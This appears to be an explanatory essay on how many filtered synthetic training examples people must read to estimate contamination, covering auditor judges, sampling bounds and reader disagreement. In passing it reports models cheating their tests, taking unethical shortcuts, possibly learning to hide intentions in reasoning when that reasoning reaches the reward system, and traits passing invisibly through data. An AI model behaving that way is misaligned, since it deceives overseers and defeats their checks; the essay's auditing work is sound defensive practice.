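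The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is clearly more accurate than the model, but with a filter, that accuracy is hard to reach. If 1.2% of accepted examples are contaminated, calling every accepted example good would be right 98.8% of the time. A second judge auditing the accepted data has to be more than 98.8% accurate to escape the limit.

Here are two hypothetical auditing judges, each checking 1,000 accepted examples, 12 of which are bad. The last row uses Kim's minimum, starting from the 1,822 examples people would need to read without a judge.

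| | Strong auditor | Weaker auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Good examples flagged | 12 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| R² | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| People must still read | 922 | 1,685 |

The strong auditor finds every bad example and still reduces the amount of data people must read by just under half. The weaker one reduces it by only 8%, although its accuracy would be considered high in most papers.

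If the judge that filtered the data returns only a verdict, using it again doesn't reduce how much people must read. It accepted every example that remains, so its verdicts can't distinguish them and R² is zero. Its scores may help if the pipeline kept them.

A developer also shouldn't put the auditor's raw flags into the calculation. The weaker auditor disagrees with people on 36 examples in 1,000, while only 12 are bad, so using its raw flags would give the estimate about three times the variance it would have without the auditor. To get the saving in the table, the developer first has to replace each flag with the probability that the example is bad, which is about 17% for examples this auditor flags and about 0.6% for the others.

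Adding more judges doesn't solve this. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions, which ask how one statement relates to another, and compared the models' votes with the spread of many people's answers. The models' average came about as close to that spread as two to four randomly chosen human labels would. Li, Yu and Li estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would come no closer than four human labels.

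Li, Yu and Li chose questions on which people often disagree, and their measure gives higher scores for matching that disagreement. It therefore doesn't measure how many readers a committee could replace when the defects are clear-cut. They did find that replacing at most two of the most accurate models in a small committee with less accurate but less similar ones made the committee's mistakes more varied and its majority vote slightly more accurate.

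### What developers report doing

Published audits are usually much smaller than these calculations require. *X-Coder* checked 150 tasks and found wrong solutions in 12.7%, which is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 19%. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* found that 8% of 100 examples were bad, so the true rate could be from 4% to 15%. Samples of this size are enough to detect that a filter leaves a substantial share of bad examples, but not to tell whether a new version of the filter is slightly better.

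Small samples are more useful for finding what kinds of faults exist. A fault in 5% of accepted examples has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 59, and a fault in 2% has the same chance in a sample of about 150. A team can write quality criteria, generate a dataset with a model, have a second instance of that model rate each example against the criteria, and drop the low-rated ones. People then read a subset of the rest, look for faults that the criteria missed, and revise the criteria for the next round.

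Each round improves the judge's instructions without anyone having to read the whole set. But the examples that led to a new rule can't show how well it works, because the team wrote the rule to catch them. Measuring the final contamination requires a fresh random sample.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude to behave better in ethical dilemmas, suggests that staff read some of the synthetic data. Claude generated documents about the principles it should follow, a new instance rewrote each one, and the team filtered them by a score for consistency with those principles. The instructions to Claude list faults that someone had evidently noticed in earlier output. Too many system prompts began with "You are", simulated users introduced themselves by name, and certain surnames kept coming up. The account doesn't state how many documents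 people read or what share remained faulty.

One result shows why people need to review the filter's criteria as well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations, which a judge had filtered to remove any where the assistant took an unethical shortcut. The model's rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they had the responses written with extra instructions about ethics and values, then applied the same filter, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets met the judge's criterion, but the responses in the second set contained more reasoning about why the shortcut was wrong, which the criterion didn't require.

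A case from outside data filtering suggests that people can catch some faults by reading a small sample. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally shown the model's private reasoning to the system that assigned rewards in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the fault.

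A random sample of 100 inputs would contain about eight affected ones, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research adds a condition that is harder to meet: the reader must know that private reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. Each affected input could look normal to someone who didn't know that. The developer would also need a representative sample early enough to act on it. The author describes this part of the post as speculation about what happened inside the company.

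An earlier fault of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so someone reading 100 random samples would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing it. For such rare faults, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the private reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. Similarly, once a reader has found a mechanical fault in synthetic data, the developer could use a program to check every example for it.

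### Readers make mistakes too

All these calculations treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree. Among the datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected, agreement was only moderate even for experts:

| Task | Readers | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot conversations | Experts | 66% | 0.49 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | 69% | 0.53 |
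| Framing of climate news | Trained annotators | 79% | 0.57 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 86% | 0.74 |

For the human check in *Who Judges Matters*, three graduate-level researchers labelled 400 pairs. The team excluded one researcher under preset quality rules, and the other two agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers who evaluate generated text have never settled what counts as human judgement or how to collect it.

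When bad examples are rare, false alarms can distort an estimate more than missed defects do. Suppose 1.2% of accepted examples are bad, readers spot 70% of those, and they wrongly reject 1% of good ones. They will report 1.8%:

0.012 × 0.70 + 0.988 × 0.01 = 0.018

More than half of the examples labeled bad in that report are good. The error is also as large as the difference between the two judges in the earlier comparison, so switching to a stricter reader halfway through could make two equal judges look different.

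A second person can quickly remove most false alarms because there are few flagged examples to reread. Missed defects are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of examples that the first reader passed. Developers can estimate what share of defects readers miss by mixing known defects into the reading queue without telling readers which they are. If readers catch 35 of 50, their detection rate is about 70%, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%. A cautious developer would use the low end, which raises the upper bound on the defect rate to 1.8% when readers find no defects in 300 examples.

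Having two people read every example also halves the number of examples they can cover. According to work cited by Li, Yu and Li, labelling more examples can be better than labelling the same ones again for some comparisons between two options, if the budget is large enough. A reasonable compromise for a filter audit is to have one person read most of the sample and two people read a random part of it, so that the developer can see how much the two readers disagree.

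If readers often disagree, the criteria may be the problem. Two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an answer on inheritance is "complete" because nobody has defined the word. Having people read more answers won't settle that, and the same ambiguity will affect a language-model judge that uses the same criteria.

### Where should people concentrate?

People learn more from reading examples whose quality is uncertain. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. She recommends that people read more of the data for the qualities on which the judge predicts human judgments poorly.

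In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 items of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. Under the best plan, people read 33 items of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan assigns most of the reading to the wrong type. Reading both types at the same rate would take about 101 items, so the best plan saves only around 7% by comparison. Across the cases she examined, the saving was at most 12.9%.

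The gain can be larger when a judge's flags separate likely defects from unlikely ones. The weaker auditor in the earlier table flags 3.6% of accepted examples and catches half of the bad ones. If people read flagged examples at about five times the rate of the others, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, they need about 1,220 examples instead of 1,822 to reach the same precision. About 85% of the reading still goes to examples the auditor didn't flag, because half of the defects are there. Someone who read only the flagged examples would estimate contamination at 0.6% instead of 1.2%.

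Disagreements between judges are especially useful for comparing two filters. If both judges filter the same candidates, any bad example that both accept adds equally to what each leaves behind, so people can skip it. Here is an invented breakdown for 100,000 candidates, with the same totals as the judges that leave 1.2% and 1.8%:

| | Bad | Good | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both judges | 800 | 77,000 | 1.0% |
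| Accepted only by the stricter judge | 200 | 4,000 | 4.8% |
| Accepted only by the more lenient judge | 700 | 4,000 | 14.9% |

Reading about 130 examples from each of the last two rows would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 13,000 from separate samples. This comparison shows which judge leaves fewer bad examples, but not how many either leaves, because the sample excludes the 800 bad examples that both judges accepted. Agreement between judges is only weak evidence that an example is good, so people always have to read a random sample of the examples that every judge accepted.

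Faults also tend to cluster. A broken prompt template or a bad source document can affect one part of a dataset and leave the rest clean, and a random sample of the whole may contain only a few examples from that part. If a dataset has 20 equal parts, an overall bound of 1% still allows up to 20% of the examples in one part to be bad. Reading 30 examples from each part, 600 in all, would give a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 10% or more of a particular part. Redwood Research similarly suggests focusing some auditing on the stages of training that most influence behaviour, such as the end.

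Some defects, such as solutions that cheat their tests, deserve more reading because they can do more harm. A developer can search for likely cheats with a program, have people read every match, and report cheats separately from ordinary mistakes.

Reading the data can't find a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text, such as those that pass to a student model through subliminal learning. The detection rate s for such a trait is zero, so the formula 3 ÷ (n × s) gives no bound at any sample size n. Experts, second readers and known defects don't help, because each example meets the criteria.
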